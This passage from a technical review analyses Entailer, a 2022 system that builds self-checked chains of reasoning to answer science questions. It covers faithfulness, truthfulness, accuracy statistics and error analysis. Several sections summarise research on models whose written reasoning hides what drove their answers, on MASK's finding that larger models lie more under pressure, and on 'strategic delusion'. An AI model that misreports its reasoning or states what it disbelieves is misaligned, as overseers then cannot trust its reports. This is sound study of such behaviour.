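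The increase from 80 to 360 seconds is larger than the number of calls would suggest. The first step takes 24 calls for each answer option. The second level has at most two steps and the third at most four, at four calls each. That adds at most 24 calls, which should roughly double the time. This may be because a GPU can process the six sets for one hypothesis together, whereas each deeper level has to wait for the one above. The timed runs may also have sampled six sets at every level, since six is the only sample size Tafjord and colleagues give.

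Algorithm 1 repeats some searches. In the worked example, it would search twice for support for "Metals conduct electricity", because that is a premise for both the suit of armor and the wooden chair. Braid stored each goal once in its graph, so it could reuse a solution wherever the goal came up again.

Running more of the search in parallel would also save time, because the answer options are independent of one another, as are the premises within a level. The REFLEX system uses the same model, at about two seconds per call, and builds graphs of about 600 nodes. Kassner and colleagues estimated that REFLEX would take several minutes per question if the calls ran one at a time, and about 10 seconds if all calls on the same level ran at once.

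## What "faithful" and "truthful" mean, and what the 2022 guarantees cover

The Entailer paper's title refers to "faithful and truthful chains of reasoning". Tafjord and colleagues call a chain faithful if the answer follows from it, and truthful if it reflects what the model itself believes. Entailer does not guarantee that a faithful chain describes how the network reached its answer, or that a truthful one contains only true statements, though the words might suggest both.

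### Three meanings of "faithful"

"Faithful" can mean that the chain determined which answer was selected. Entailer guarantees this by always returning the hypothesis with the highest-scoring proof. Tafjord and colleagues contrast it with Macaw, which writes its explanations after answering. They also tested a variant in which direct answers compete with proofs, and they acknowledge that it loses the guarantee because a direct answer can win without having the best proof.

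A chain can determine the answer without being a good argument for it. A program that always chose the option with the longest chain would also be faithful in this sense.

The paper's abstract uses "faithful" in another sense, to mean that the answer follows from the premises. Entailer's answers are faithful in this sense only when its entailment scores are right. For example, when Entailer concluded that new leaves begin to grow during the fall, the answer came from the chain, but the premises didn't entail it. The researchers sometimes switch between the two meanings. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one in which the answer follows from the system's beliefs, but then call TeachMe's answers faithful because the highest-scoring proof determines them. That would guarantee that the answers follow from those beliefs only if the model never gave a high score to an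 invalid step.

The most demanding meaning of "faithful" is that the chain describes the computation that produced the answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes a similar definition from Jacovi and Goldberg, under which a faithful interpretation accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction. It also lists two ways written reasoning can fail, by including something that played no part in the prediction or by leaving out something that helped cause it.

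Whether Entailer meets this standard depends on whether we mean the whole system or the language model inside it. Kassner and colleagues make the same distinction in their paper on REFLEX. They claim that its explanations accurately represent the reasoning of the whole system, which consists of the language model and the constraint solver built on top of it, but they make no claims about how the language model reasons internally.

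The Entailer paper has no such disclaimer, but the same limit applies. A reader could check everything the program does with the scores, because it only multiplies and compares them. But the scores come from a network with 11 billion parameters, and the tree doesn't show how the network produced them. A score of 0.98 for "Metals conduct electricity" might reflect something we would recognise as knowledge of metals, or how often those words occur together.

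Even as an account of the whole system, the displayed tree is incomplete, because it shows only the winning answer. In the worked example, the suit of armor won with a score of 0.895, and the wooden chair scored 0.377. If the chair had scored 0.89, the answer would have been much less secure, but the tree for the armor would have looked the same. The program has the losing chains and their scores, so a fuller display could include them.

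### Comparing Entailer with chain-of-thought

Research on chain-of-thought prompting has mostly tested the strictest meaning of "faithful". In a common experiment, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that the answer is probably B. If the hint changes the model's answer but the written reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning omits a cause of that answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study of reasoning models by Chen and colleagues, in which the written reasoning mentioned the model's reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

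*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews other evidence, including a 2026 finding that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. But it also cites work showing that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task.

Entailer's program always needs its chain. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three conditions for checking this kind of dependence:

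- Sufficiency: the reasoning determines the answer.
- Completeness: the reasoning captures everything in the prompt that bears on the answer.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Together, these conditions rule out a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that skips the reasoning. Entailer's program has no such shortcut, because an answer hypothesis's direct score does not count towards its final score.

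But the shortcut can still affect the scores, because the model's input includes the conclusion when it scores a step. Other models tend to accept invalid arguments for true conclusions (see the earlier section on Entailer's checks). If Entailer's model does the same, its judgment of the answer influences the entailment score and therefore the proof score.

A premise that almost repeats the hypothesis has a similar effect. It will probably get about the same direct score as the hypothesis, so the answer depends largely on the direct judgment that the chain was supposed to replace. Tafjord and colleagues found some of these premises among Entailer's mistakes.

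Researchers could look for these shortcuts by changing the fact that a chain treats as decisive. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes such a test for chain-of-thought reasoning. If a model says that a certain factor decided its answer, researchers change that factor and check whether the model then behaves as its reasoning implies. To test Entailer, they could ask whether leather armor conducts electricity. If the model relied on the armor being metal, it should give that hypothesis a much lower score. Tafjord and colleagues did not test their chains in this way.

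### True to the model or true in the world

In Entailer's usage, a chain is truthful if the model affirms everything in it. Many people would call this honesty. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines truthfulness and honesty separately, and adds a third property that connects them. The table applies these definitions to Entailer's false premise that desert plants grow closer together to conserve water.

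| Property | Definition, for any statement S | The false premise about desert plants |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | If the system states S, then S is true | Fails |
| Honest | If the system states S, then it believes S | Holds, if belief means answering "yes" |
| Undeluded | If the system believes S, then S is true | Fails |

A system that is honest and has no false beliefs must also be truthful. Entailer's filter checks for honesty by removing premises that the model would deny, but it can't detect false beliefs.

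A chain can be faithful and truthful by Entailer's definitions and still lead to a wrong answer, as the desert-plants chain did. That chain selected the answer, the answer follows from the premises, and the model affirmed both premises.

A chain like this is still useful to a reader who knows something about deserts, because it states the false belief explicitly and the reader can reject it. A reader who doesn't know the subject could easily find the explanation convincing. Evans and colleagues specifically want AI systems to avoid plausible explanations with false premises.

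This is one reason they prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard. Another is that we can check whether a statement is true without first deciding what it means for an AI system to believe something. They also worry about "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system both for being honest and for saying something false, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood.

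Entailer's training did not create this incentive, because the model learned its truth scores by matching labels and got no reward when its premises helped an answer win. If a developer instead trained the model to produce winning chains, it might learn to give high scores to whatever premises those chains needed, and the chains would still pass the self-check.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt pressures the model to say something false, and others elicit its belief with neutral wording. The benchmark measures honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts.

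Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (rank correlation of −0.60). Newer models may behave differently, but the result shows that progress on one measure doesn't guarantee progress on the other.

Entailer's filter makes much the same comparison as MASK's honesty test. The generated premise is the statement, the direct score gives the belief, and the program discards the premise if the two disagree. Having to support a fixed hypothesis also puts mild pressure on the model, which led an early version of Entailer to write that animals have six legs. MASK also measures accuracy, but Entailer has no equivalent check. Based on MASK's results, a larger model would probably have fewer false beliefs about deserts, but not because of the self-check.

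### Objection: the reasons come after the conclusion

Entailer starts with a hypothesis and then writes premises to support it. This looks like rationalisation, since the model never reasons forward from its own knowledge. It will also write an argument for any hypothesis, so we learn almost nothing from the existence of a chain.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues' conversation about the penny seems to support the objection. TeachMe first justified its conclusion by saying that a penny is made of magnetic metal. When the user corrected this, it kept the conclusion and gave a new false reason, that a magnet can attract copper. A person who replaced a refuted reason so quickly would seem to have decided on the answer in advance.

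The best reply is that the program chooses an answer only after comparing the competing chains. Lawyers in a trial also argue for conclusions chosen in advance, but the verdict can still depend on their arguments. In the rest of the conversation, the reasons did affect the outcome, since TeachMe changed its answer to "cannot" when the user said that a magnet can't attract copper.

The armor example shows the same dependence. Suppose the model's direct score for "A suit of armor is made of metal" fell from 0.90 to 0.45, below the cut-off. If no other set of premises survived, the suit of armor would score 0, and the wooden chair could be chosen with a score of 0.377. That would be a bad answer, but the reasoning behind it would not be a rationalisation of an answer already chosen.

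This reply holds only if the scores depend on the reasons. If the model scores a step highly mainly because it already judges the conclusion true, then comparing chains is partly just comparing direct answers. On 51 of the 500 OBQA questions, Entailer's chain led to a wrong answer when direct answering would have been right, so the chains were not simply repeating the direct judgments. Some of these disagreements could be due to noise in the scores, though, so they don't show that the scores properly reflected every reason.

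The winning chain decides the system's answer, so the objection is wrong about the system as a whole, though it may be right about some individual scores inside the network.

### Objection: the model learned its verdicts from people

Because Entailer's model learned its truth scores from people's labels, those scores might reflect what a crowdworker would say instead of what the model believes.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study a general form of this problem. They imagine an AI system that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. During training, its developers can check its answers about these measurements, but not its answers about whether the sun was shining, because they have no record of sunshine.

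When the developers ask about the sun, they want the system to give its own best estimate, but training could instead produce a system that gives whatever answer its evaluators would rate as correct. The two systems would behave identically whenever the evaluators were right, so even perfect feedback during training could not distinguish them. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour can guarantee an honest system.

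The result means that accurate labels alone can't establish that a direct score reflects a belief. It is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that a dishonest system is likely. It also concerns idealised systems that act optimally under any change to their environment, and Entailer's model is not one of them.

Tafjord and colleagues have a good reply if their claim is only about the trained model. The same network is trained on the labels, writes the premises and answers the questions. Nobody needs to know what the original T5 would have output to ask whether the current model affirms its own premises.

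The subject matter also makes the problem less serious. Crowdworkers could look up elementary science facts online before labelling them. A model that reports its beliefs and a model that predicts people's labels will almost always agree on a question such as whether steel is a metal. Their answers would differ on common misconceptions, such as the belief that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and on questions that people can't check.

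However, the reply limits what Entailer's chains can show. Tafjord and colleagues describe the chains as a window into the model's beliefs, which may be fair if "the model" is the one they retrained. It would be a mistake to treat the chains as evidence of what T5 learned from its original training text without comparing the two models' judgments of the same statements, and the Entailer paper reports no such comparison. Prompting an existing model to check its own premises would avoid this difficulty, although that model's earlier training may also have included human feedback.

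### Objection: one "yes" is a thin test of belief

Entailer counts a statement as a belief if the model affirms it once, in one wording, even if the model would deny a paraphrase or an implication of it. Tafjord and colleagues mention a stronger definition that would also cover paraphrases and implications, but they don't use it. They also acknowledge that the model may affirm contradictory statements, which makes its beliefs less clear.

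Kassner and colleagues show that this happens. In one example, the model affirms both that spiders give live birth and that they don't. They also measured how consistent Entailer's model was across the belief graphs that REFLEX built. When the model accepted a rule's premises, it also accepted the conclusion for 88.2% of rules on OBQA and 85.7% on QuaRTz. The graphs can include rules that the model considers weak, so some of the remaining 12% to 14% may not be real contradictions.

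The desert-plants answer must involve an inconsistency of this kind. Direct answering got this question right, so the model gave the correct option a higher direct score than the one about plants growing closer together. If that wrong option scored above 0.5, the model affirmed two competing answers. If it scored below 0.5, the model rejected a conclusion after accepting both the premises and the step that led to it. Either way, the displayed chain omits a conflicting judgment by the model.

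Newer studies test a model's beliefs more strictly. Ren and colleagues ask for a model's belief three times and, for yes/no propositions, add two indirect questions. If the answers conflict, they record the model as having no belief. Larger models passed these checks more often. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) samples five answers to each question and counts only a consistent position as the model's default belief.

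Repeating the same question would add little to Entailer's test. A direct score of 0.9 already means that the model would answer "true" about nine times in ten if we sampled its answers. The score doesn't show whether a different wording would change that probability. Checking this by scoring each premise in five wordings would raise the number of calls for a two-premise set from four to 12, not counting any needed to write the new wordings.

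The best reply to the objection is that a single answer can be a reasonable measurement of a belief without being the belief itself. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by giving models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they asked 16 questions that depended on the same unknown fact, such as whether a patient has the disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked the model to make a decision or accept a bet.

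They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number, z, for the model's degree of belief in that case. For a yes/no decision, their formula is:

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

The values of a and b depend on the question but not on the case. If a model has a stable belief, researchers should be able to estimate z from some of its responses and predict the others.

This worked well for the most capable models, whose predictions generally scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It worked much less well for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's stated probability was a fairly good measure of the underlying belief, especially for capable models.

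These results partly support Entailer's method. Asking a model once can work when its answers are consistent with one another, as those of the strongest recent models often are. Entailer's 2022 model is much weaker, and its record on implications suggests that its beliefs are less stable. A single query is therefore easier to justify in a system that applies the same method to a newer model than in Entailer itself.

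Even consistent answers would leave some doubt about what happens inside the network. Evans and colleagues suggest that a good way of attributing beliefs to an AI system should predict its behaviour and correspond to the computations that cause that behaviour. Entailer's test measures only behaviour. *Did you lie?* (2026) points out that different internal beliefs could produce the same behaviour, and it lists two other sources of evidence: a model's internal activity, and experiments in which researchers deliberately give a model a belief. It does not claim that any of these is enough by itself.

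## Accuracy compared with direct answering since 2022

Entailer was about as accurate when it built and checked chains as when it answered directly, by scoring each hypothesis once and picking the highest. This met the goal of Tafjord and colleagues, who wanted to add explanations without losing accuracy. But their test sets were too small to rule out a difference of several points, and figures from two later papers suggest that chains may lower accuracy.

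### The 2022 results

Backward chaining and direct answering used the same frozen model, which had not been trained on either test set. Tafjord and colleagues consider the comparison fair because the model learned from the same training data both to judge single statements and to build chains.

The experiments covered four settings for the chains, with either one or six sets of premises for each answer hypothesis and a maximum depth of either one or three. The best setting, with six sets and a maximum depth of three, answered 75.2% of the 500 OBQA questions correctly, the same as direct answering. On the 557 QuaRTz questions it scored 75.4%, compared with 74.1% for direct answering, a difference of seven questions.

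Writing six sets instead of one always raised accuracy slightly, but the search took about six times as much computation. Extra sets make it more likely that the program will find a good argument for the right answer, but also that a bad argument for a wrong answer will pass the checks. The small gain suggests that right answers benefited slightly more.

Raising the maximum proof depth from one to three made no significant difference to accuracy. Tafjord and colleagues point out that readers may still learn more from deeper proofs. Someone who only wants the answer could use one-step proofs, which are much faster.

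The chain scores come from the best of four settings, whereas direct answering had only one. Choosing the best setting after seeing the test scores favours whichever one was lucky. The effect is probably small here, because the best setting was the most thorough search, which most people would have chosen in advance.

### What a tie on 500 questions can show

A different set of 500 questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. For a score of 75.2% on 500 questions, it is:

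√(0.752 × 0.248 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points

Entailer's accuracy on questions like these is plausibly between 71% and 79%, a 95% confidence interval that extends about two standard errors on either side of its measured score.

We can compare the two methods more precisely because they answered the same questions. Questions that both got right or both got wrong don't favour either method, so only the others matter. Tafjord and colleagues don't say which setting produced the 51 OBQA questions, mentioned earlier, that direct answering got right and Entailer got wrong. If it was the best one, the equal totals mean that Entailer must also have got 51 questions right that direct answering got wrong:

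| | Direct answer right | Direct answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chain's answer right | 325 | 51 |
| Chain's answer wrong | 51 | 73 |

The standard error of the difference between the methods is then √(51 + 51) / 500, or about 2.0 points. "No significant difference" therefore means that chains could be up to 4 points better or worse. To detect a true difference of one point reliably, researchers would need at least 7,800 questions, more than OBQA contains. Answering that many with the deeper search, at about 360 seconds per question, would take one GPU over a month.

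Tafjord and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy from using proofs, but they could easily have missed a loss of two or three points. Their results therefore do not support their occasional claim that the explanations come without any loss of accuracy.

The table also shows that only one of the two methods was right on 102 questions, about a fifth of the test. Switching from direct answers to chains would lose 51 right answers and gain 51 others, leaving the total unchanged. If the methods' errors were unrelated, only one method would have been right on about 187 questions, so they do share many errors. Still, these differences are another reason not to treat a chain as an explanation of the answer that the model would have given directly.

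### Letting the more confident method answer

If each method is right on 51 questions that the other gets wrong, choosing the correct answer whenever either method produces it would score 427 out of 500, or 85.4%. Tafjord and colleagues tried a simple version of this idea, a combined mode that returns whichever method's answer has the higher confidence. For example, if direct answering gives option A a score of 0.97 and the best chain supports option B with a score of 0.91, the combined mode answers A.

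This mode did not significantly improve accuracy. Its answer was not the one with the best proof for 16.8% of OBQA questions (about 84) and 14.2% of QuaRTz questions (about 79).

A likely reason for the poor result is that the two scores are on different scales. A proof score is a product, so a one-step proof with three scores of 0.97 gets only 0.91. A direct answer with a score of 0.97 would beat it, even though the model gave every judgment the same score. The OBQA figures fit this explanation. If they all refer to the same setting, the two methods chose different answers on at least 102 questions, and the combined mode chose the direct answer on 84 of them.

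A deeper search helped slightly more in the combined mode, though again not significantly. This makes sense if proof scores were too low to compete, since searching deeper can only raise them.

### Later tests of the same model

TeachMe and REFLEX both use Entailer's 11-billion-parameter model, so they provide further comparisons between reasoned and direct answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

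| System | Test questions | With reasoning | Direct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailer, best setting | OBQA (500) | 75.2 | 75.2 | 0.0 |
| Entailer, best setting | QuaRTz (557) | 75.4 | 74.1 | +1.3 |
| TeachMe, before feedback | OBQA (500) | 72.6 | 75.2 | −2.6 |
| TeachMe, before feedback | QuaRTz (557) | 73.6 | 74.1 | −0.5 |
| REFLEX | OBQA (500) | 75.0 | 74.0 | +1.0 |
| REFLEX | EntailmentBank (339) | 79.9 | 79.4 | +0.5 |
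| REFLEX | QuaRTz (784) | 80.0 | 80.2 | −0.2 |

None of these differences is large compared with its likely error. The seven tests are also not independent, because all use the same model and several share the same questions.

Chaining compares worst with direct answering in TeachMe's OBQA result, where it gets 13 fewer answers right. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues mainly blame the self-checks, especially the entailment check, which sometimes accepted a bad step. The smaller search may also have contributed. TeachMe writes one proof for each fact it retrieves from its memory and one without a retrieved fact. Before any feedback the memory is empty, so each option gets only one proof, much as in Entailer's greedy setting.

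The QuaRTz rows use two different sets of questions. QuaRTz was designed so that its training and test questions share no background facts, but TeachMe needed some overlap so that a correction to one question could help with another. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues therefore split the training questions again, and the Entailer paper used the same 557 questions. Direct answering scored 74.1% on these 557 and 80.2% on the 784 questions used for REFLEX. This six-point gap between two samples from one dataset is larger than any difference between methods in the table, so only scores from the same row are comparable.

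Baseline scores sometimes differed even on the same questions. Direct answering scored 75.2% on OBQA in the Entailer paper and 74.0% in the REFLEX paper, although both used the same model and report a test set of the same size. This gap of six questions is larger than REFLEX's gain over its own baseline. Small differences in the input or in the handling of ties might account for it. In the REFLEX paper, Kassner and colleagues gave partial credit when a system chose several answers including the right one, and the credit a random guess would earn when it chose none.

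REFLEX is also a less direct test of chains than Entailer, because the model's direct judgments of the answer options contribute to its result. Kassner and colleagues describe all three of their tests as zero-shot, but this is only partly true of EntailmentBank. Entailer's model was trained on EntailmentBank's training questions, and the researchers tuned nine of REFLEX's settings on the dataset's development questions. This may be why both methods scored well there.

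### Accuracy after feedback

TeachMe overtook direct answering once it had received corrections. In the main experiment, a program simulated the user. Whenever TeachMe got a training question wrong, the program added the central science fact behind that question to TeachMe's memory. For each test question, TeachMe then retrieved up to five facts from the memory. Its accuracy rose from 72.6% to 77.0% on OBQA and from 73.6% to 75.9% on QuaRTz.

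Both scores are higher than those for direct answering, but direct answering was given no extra facts. Entailer's model can also read supplied facts when it scores a single hypothesis, so a fairer test would have given both methods the same facts. The result shows that outside information helps, but not that chains make better use of it.

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues found 74 OBQA questions on which feedback changed TeachMe's answer from wrong to right. The net gain was only 22 questions, so feedback must also have changed 52 answers from right to wrong. In a sample of 50 improvements, the researchers found 12 that were lucky, because TeachMe had retrieved an irrelevant fact and connected it to the right answer with an incoherent proof.

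A smaller experiment used eight real users from the researchers' own organisation. Each user corrected TeachMe's beliefs on five questions, which took 19 minutes on average. Accuracy on 26 related questions then rose from 38% to 55%. The starting score was low because the researchers had deliberately picked topics that TeachMe found difficult, so these figures are weak evidence of its general accuracy.

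### Depth and the size of the model

Weir and colleagues reimplemented Entailer to compare it with NELLIE, their own system, which builds proofs from a collection of facts. They tested the original 11-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter version that they trained on Entailer's data in consultation with its developers. The questions came from EntailmentBank and WorldTree, which both draw on ARC. The table gives overall accuracy in per cent, with separate scores for ARC's easy and challenge questions in brackets.

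| Model | Maximum depth | EntailmentBank | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 billion | 3 | 73.2 (77.3, 64.2) | 73.2 (76.7, 64.6) |
| 11 billion | 1 | 71.1 (76.4, 59.4) | 74.1 (78.7, 63.0) |
| 3 billion | 3 | 48.7 (52.8, 39.6) | 45.2 (50.1, 33.3) |
| 3 billion | 1 | 64.9 (71.2, 50.9) | 47.7 (51.6, 38.5) |

For the larger model, the results match the 2022 finding that depth makes little difference. Deeper proofs scored 2.1 points higher on EntailmentBank and 0.9 points lower on WorldTree. They did better on challenge questions in both datasets, as we would expect if hard questions need more steps. But the largest of these gains, from 59.4% to 64.2%, is probably only five questions.

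For the smaller model, deeper proofs lowered accuracy on EntailmentBank by 16.2 points, far too much to be chance. A deeper search can do harm only if the model gives high scores to false premises or invalid steps. If the model had merely written useless premises, the checks would have rejected them and the one-step scores would have stayed the same.

Such errors do more harm as the search gets deeper, because of the upward bias in scores described earlier. Suppose a search beneath a premise has a 5% chance of finding a bad argument that the model overrates. A question with three wrong options has six premises directly beneath them, so the chance that at least one gets an undeserved boost is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. If a weaker model overrates bad arguments 30% of the time, the chance rises to 88%. These rates are hypothetical, but they show how a moderate decline in the quality of the checks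 could do a lot of damage. The right answer benefits less from the same bias, since its premises often have high scores already and have little room to rise.

With one-step proofs, the smaller model scored 64.9% on EntailmentBank but only 47.7% on WorldTree, although the larger model scored about the same on both. Deeper proofs lowered the smaller model's WorldTree score by only 2.5 points. Perhaps WorldTree questions are particularly hard for a small model, or perhaps the two one-step runs differed in some way. The evidence for a large drop with depth is therefore a single result that may not be typical.

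### A possible cost of chains

Weir and colleagues report no direct-answer scores, so their table doesn't show whether chains helped or hurt. Kassner and colleagues tested direct answering with the same 11-billion-parameter model on EntailmentBank's 339 test questions. Weir and colleagues probably used the same questions, since their percentages fit a test set of exactly 339. Direct answering scored 79.4%, compared with 73.2% for Entailer's chains at a depth of three, a difference of 21 questions.

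If the two methods disagreed about as often here as they did on OBQA, chance alone would rarely produce a gap this large. The gap is some of the strongest evidence that chains reduce accuracy, but it is weakened by the fact that the two scores come from different teams using their own programs. Weir and colleagues may have generated fewer sets of premises for each hypothesis. They also counted a question as wrong if the system found no proof for any option, whereas direct answering always gives an answer.

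A single experiment could settle whether backward chaining or direct answering is more accurate by running both in the same program on EntailmentBank and reporting how often each was right when the other was wrong.

### Larger models in 2022

Entailer's accuracy was good for its size. Tafjord and colleagues cite GPT-3 scores on OBQA of 57.6% with no examples in the prompt and 65.4% with a few. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as Entailer, but no special training in science questions.

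In the same year, *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) tested a method that scored much higher. Large models were given a few example questions with written reasoning, then produced 40 pieces of reasoning for each new question, and the most common final answer was chosen. Tafjord and colleagues report that this method reached 91.0% on OBQA with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, and 88.4% with a version of GPT-3.

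The models behind these scores were much larger than Entailer and had seen examples of the task, so the scores don't show that unchecked reasoning is better than Entailer's checked chains. It is more useful to compare different ways of using the same model. Wang and colleagues found that adding written reasoning to the examples sometimes made a model less accurate than giving it only questions and answers. On three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, ordinary chain-of-thought prompting did worse than prompting without reasoning. Voting over 40 samples usually removed this disadvantage and brought a gain on most tasks.

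The exceptions included judging whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' training had included many such examples, so the models could answer from memory, and having to give reasons slightly reduced their accuracy. Similarly, in the Jupiter example, breaking down a familiar fact gave Entailer nothing easier to judge.

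A single bad argument also has little effect on a vote among 40. Entailer samples several sets of premises too, but it keeps only the highest-scoring set, so one overrated argument can decide the answer. A system could check each premise and then vote among the surviving chains, but it would need another way to choose which chain to show the reader.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

OBQA scores for models released in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, though researchers still use the dataset. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), for example, includes it in a benchmark for reasoning models. OBQA has probably become less useful for comparing the accuracy of strong models, since PaLM's 91.0% was already close to the 92% that Mihaylov and colleagues estimated for people. If a current model gets nearly every question right directly, a chain can hardly improve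 its accuracy, and even a harmful method might make it miss only a few more questions.

The tests of self-checked chains described above all used T5 models, so they don't show how such chains would affect a current model. More recent evidence concerns free-form reasoning, with no check on each premise. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares the accuracy of several models with this "thinking" switched on and off. Its tests include SimpleQA, which has questions about single facts, and FRAMES, which has questions that require several facts combined.

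| Model | SimpleQA, off | SimpleQA, on | FRAMES, off | FRAMES, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 14.6 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 22.0 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 32.8 |

Thinking helped all three models, and it helped each more on FRAMES than on SimpleQA. This fits Tafjord and colleagues' view that reasoning is most useful when an answer depends on a combination of facts. But the gains on SimpleQA fit less well with their view that a proof may do little for a question that only requires looking up a fact.

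Part of the explanation may be that thinking made GPT-5 answer more often. Without thinking, it answered 14.6% of FRAMES questions correctly and gave false answers to 10.4%. If both figures are shares of all the questions, it gave no answer to the other 75%. With thinking, that share fell to about 20%. A multiple-choice test such as OBQA offers no similar gain, because direct answering already picks an option for every question.

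Thinking also did not reliably reduce false answers. GPT-5's false-answer rate fell from 24.5% to 14.9% on SimpleQA but rose from 10.4% to 15.4% on FRAMES. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more right answers on SimpleQA with thinking, but its false-answer rate rose from 29.1% to 48.1%. A self-check might have caught some of the false answers.

The expected benefit is smaller for easier questions. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises the findings of OptimalThinkingBench, a 2025 benchmark that covers 72 subject areas where thinking brings little or no improvement. Extra reasoning tends to help with arithmetic, formal logic and strategy games, but often doesn't help with general-knowledge questions, and unnecessary reasoning can make answers worse. SimpleQA is probably an exception because its facts are obscure enough that models often fail to recall them at the first attempt. Most of the elementary science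 in OBQA is more familiar, so a current model would probably gain little accuracy on it from any kind of reasoning.

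## How good the chains are: human ratings and causes of error

A bad argument can lead to the right answer, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether Entailer's chains are good explanations. Tafjord and colleagues asked people to rate chains that led to right answers, and looked for the mistakes in 51 chains that led to wrong ones.

### The 2022 rating study

Six annotators from the researchers' own institute, aged 20 to 60, compared explanations for the correct answers to 100 questions from OBQA's development set. For each question, they saw one explanation from Entailer and one from Macaw, in scrambled order. They didn't know that two different systems had written them. They answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to four questions about each explanation:

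- Does the conclusion clearly follow from the premises?
- Are all the premises correct?
- Are all the premises relevant?
- Does the explanation add something new and useful, or does it only reword the conclusion?

The annotators then said which explanation they preferred, or that the two were similar.

Human raters judged that the conclusion clearly followed in over 70% of Entailer's explanations and 34% of Macaw's. They preferred Entailer's explanation in 57% of the pairs and Macaw's in 23%. With 100 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 to 10 points, so these differences are too large to be due to chance.

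The annotators probably disliked gaps like the one in Macaw's explanation of why a penny can serve as an electrical conductor. The whole explanation is "Metal is an electrical conductor", which leaves out the fact that a penny is metal. Entailer's premises are that a penny is made of copper and that copper is a conductor. Macaw also tended to pad its explanations, and the one for why plants need light contains the same sentence about photosynthesis twice.

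The annotators judged about 90% of Entailer's premises correct, were unsure about nearly all the others, and marked only one incorrect. Tafjord and colleagues conclude that chains for correct answers contain few false beliefs and that the doubtful premises were mostly vague. Their example of a vague premise is "Claws are used for cracking open shells", although in their appendix this sentence is part of an explanation by Macaw.

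### What the ratings leave open

Macaw is a weak baseline on the first question because Entailer was trained to write premises that entail a conclusion, whereas Macaw writes free-form sentences after it has chosen an answer. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of Entailer's advantage comes from its self-check and how much from its training.

Tafjord and colleagues could have tested how much the checks helped by asking people to rate chains from the same model with the checks switched off. They decided against this because they thought it was obvious that more false premises and bad steps would get through, and they say that a sample confirmed this. But the size of the difference matters. The checks would have added little if the conclusion had clearly followed in 65% of unchecked chains, but would have accounted for most of Entailer's lead over Macaw if the figure had been 40%.

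The study is also narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract mentions two datasets just before it gives the 70% figure, but all the rated explanations were for OBQA questions.

The annotators saw only one-step chains, but when Entailer could use up to three levels of reasoning on the OBQA test questions, 68% of its winning trees had more than one level. Each extra step can add a mistake. If every step had a 70% chance of clearly following, independently of the others, all the steps would clearly follow in 49% of two-step trees and 34% of three-step trees. The real figures, which nobody measured in 2022, may be higher because Entailer adds a lower step only when the step scores better than the statement it supports.

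The annotators rated only chains for correct answers, but users don't know which answers are correct. Entailer answered about 75% of the OBQA test questions correctly. If 70% of those correct answers had a chain that clearly supported them, a user would get both a correct answer and a clearly supporting chain on only about 53% of questions.

### What went wrong in 51 chains

Tafjord and colleagues also examined the 51 OBQA test questions that Entailer's chain got wrong and direct answering got right. They report the causes as percentages, which we can convert to numbers of questions.

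| Cause | Share | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | 33% | 17 | Desert plants have to grow closer together to conserve water. |
| Faulty question | 20% | 10 | It is unclear whether "animal" includes humans. |
| Near-tautology | 20% | 10 | One premise almost repeats the conclusion. |
| Invalid step | 10% | 5 | Old leaves fall in the fall and new leaves begin to grow, so new leaves begin to grow in the fall. |
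| Backward inference | 9% | 5 | Cooking food requires heating it and fire can heat things, so cooking food requires a fire. |
| Quantifiers and exceptions | 8% | 4 | Seeds are often inside fruits and a strawberry is a fruit, so seeds are often inside a strawberry. |

The last four causes are reasoning errors, and together they account for 47% of the cases. The ten faulty questions were ambiguous or had more than one acceptable answer, so Entailer's chains for them may have been good. Reasoning errors caused 24 of the other 41 failures, or 59%.

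These proportions may not apply to all of Entailer's mistakes. Direct answering got all 51 of these questions right, so the model had enough information to choose the correct option. False beliefs are probably more common among the questions that both methods got wrong, which the researchers did not analyse.

### Why true premises are not enough

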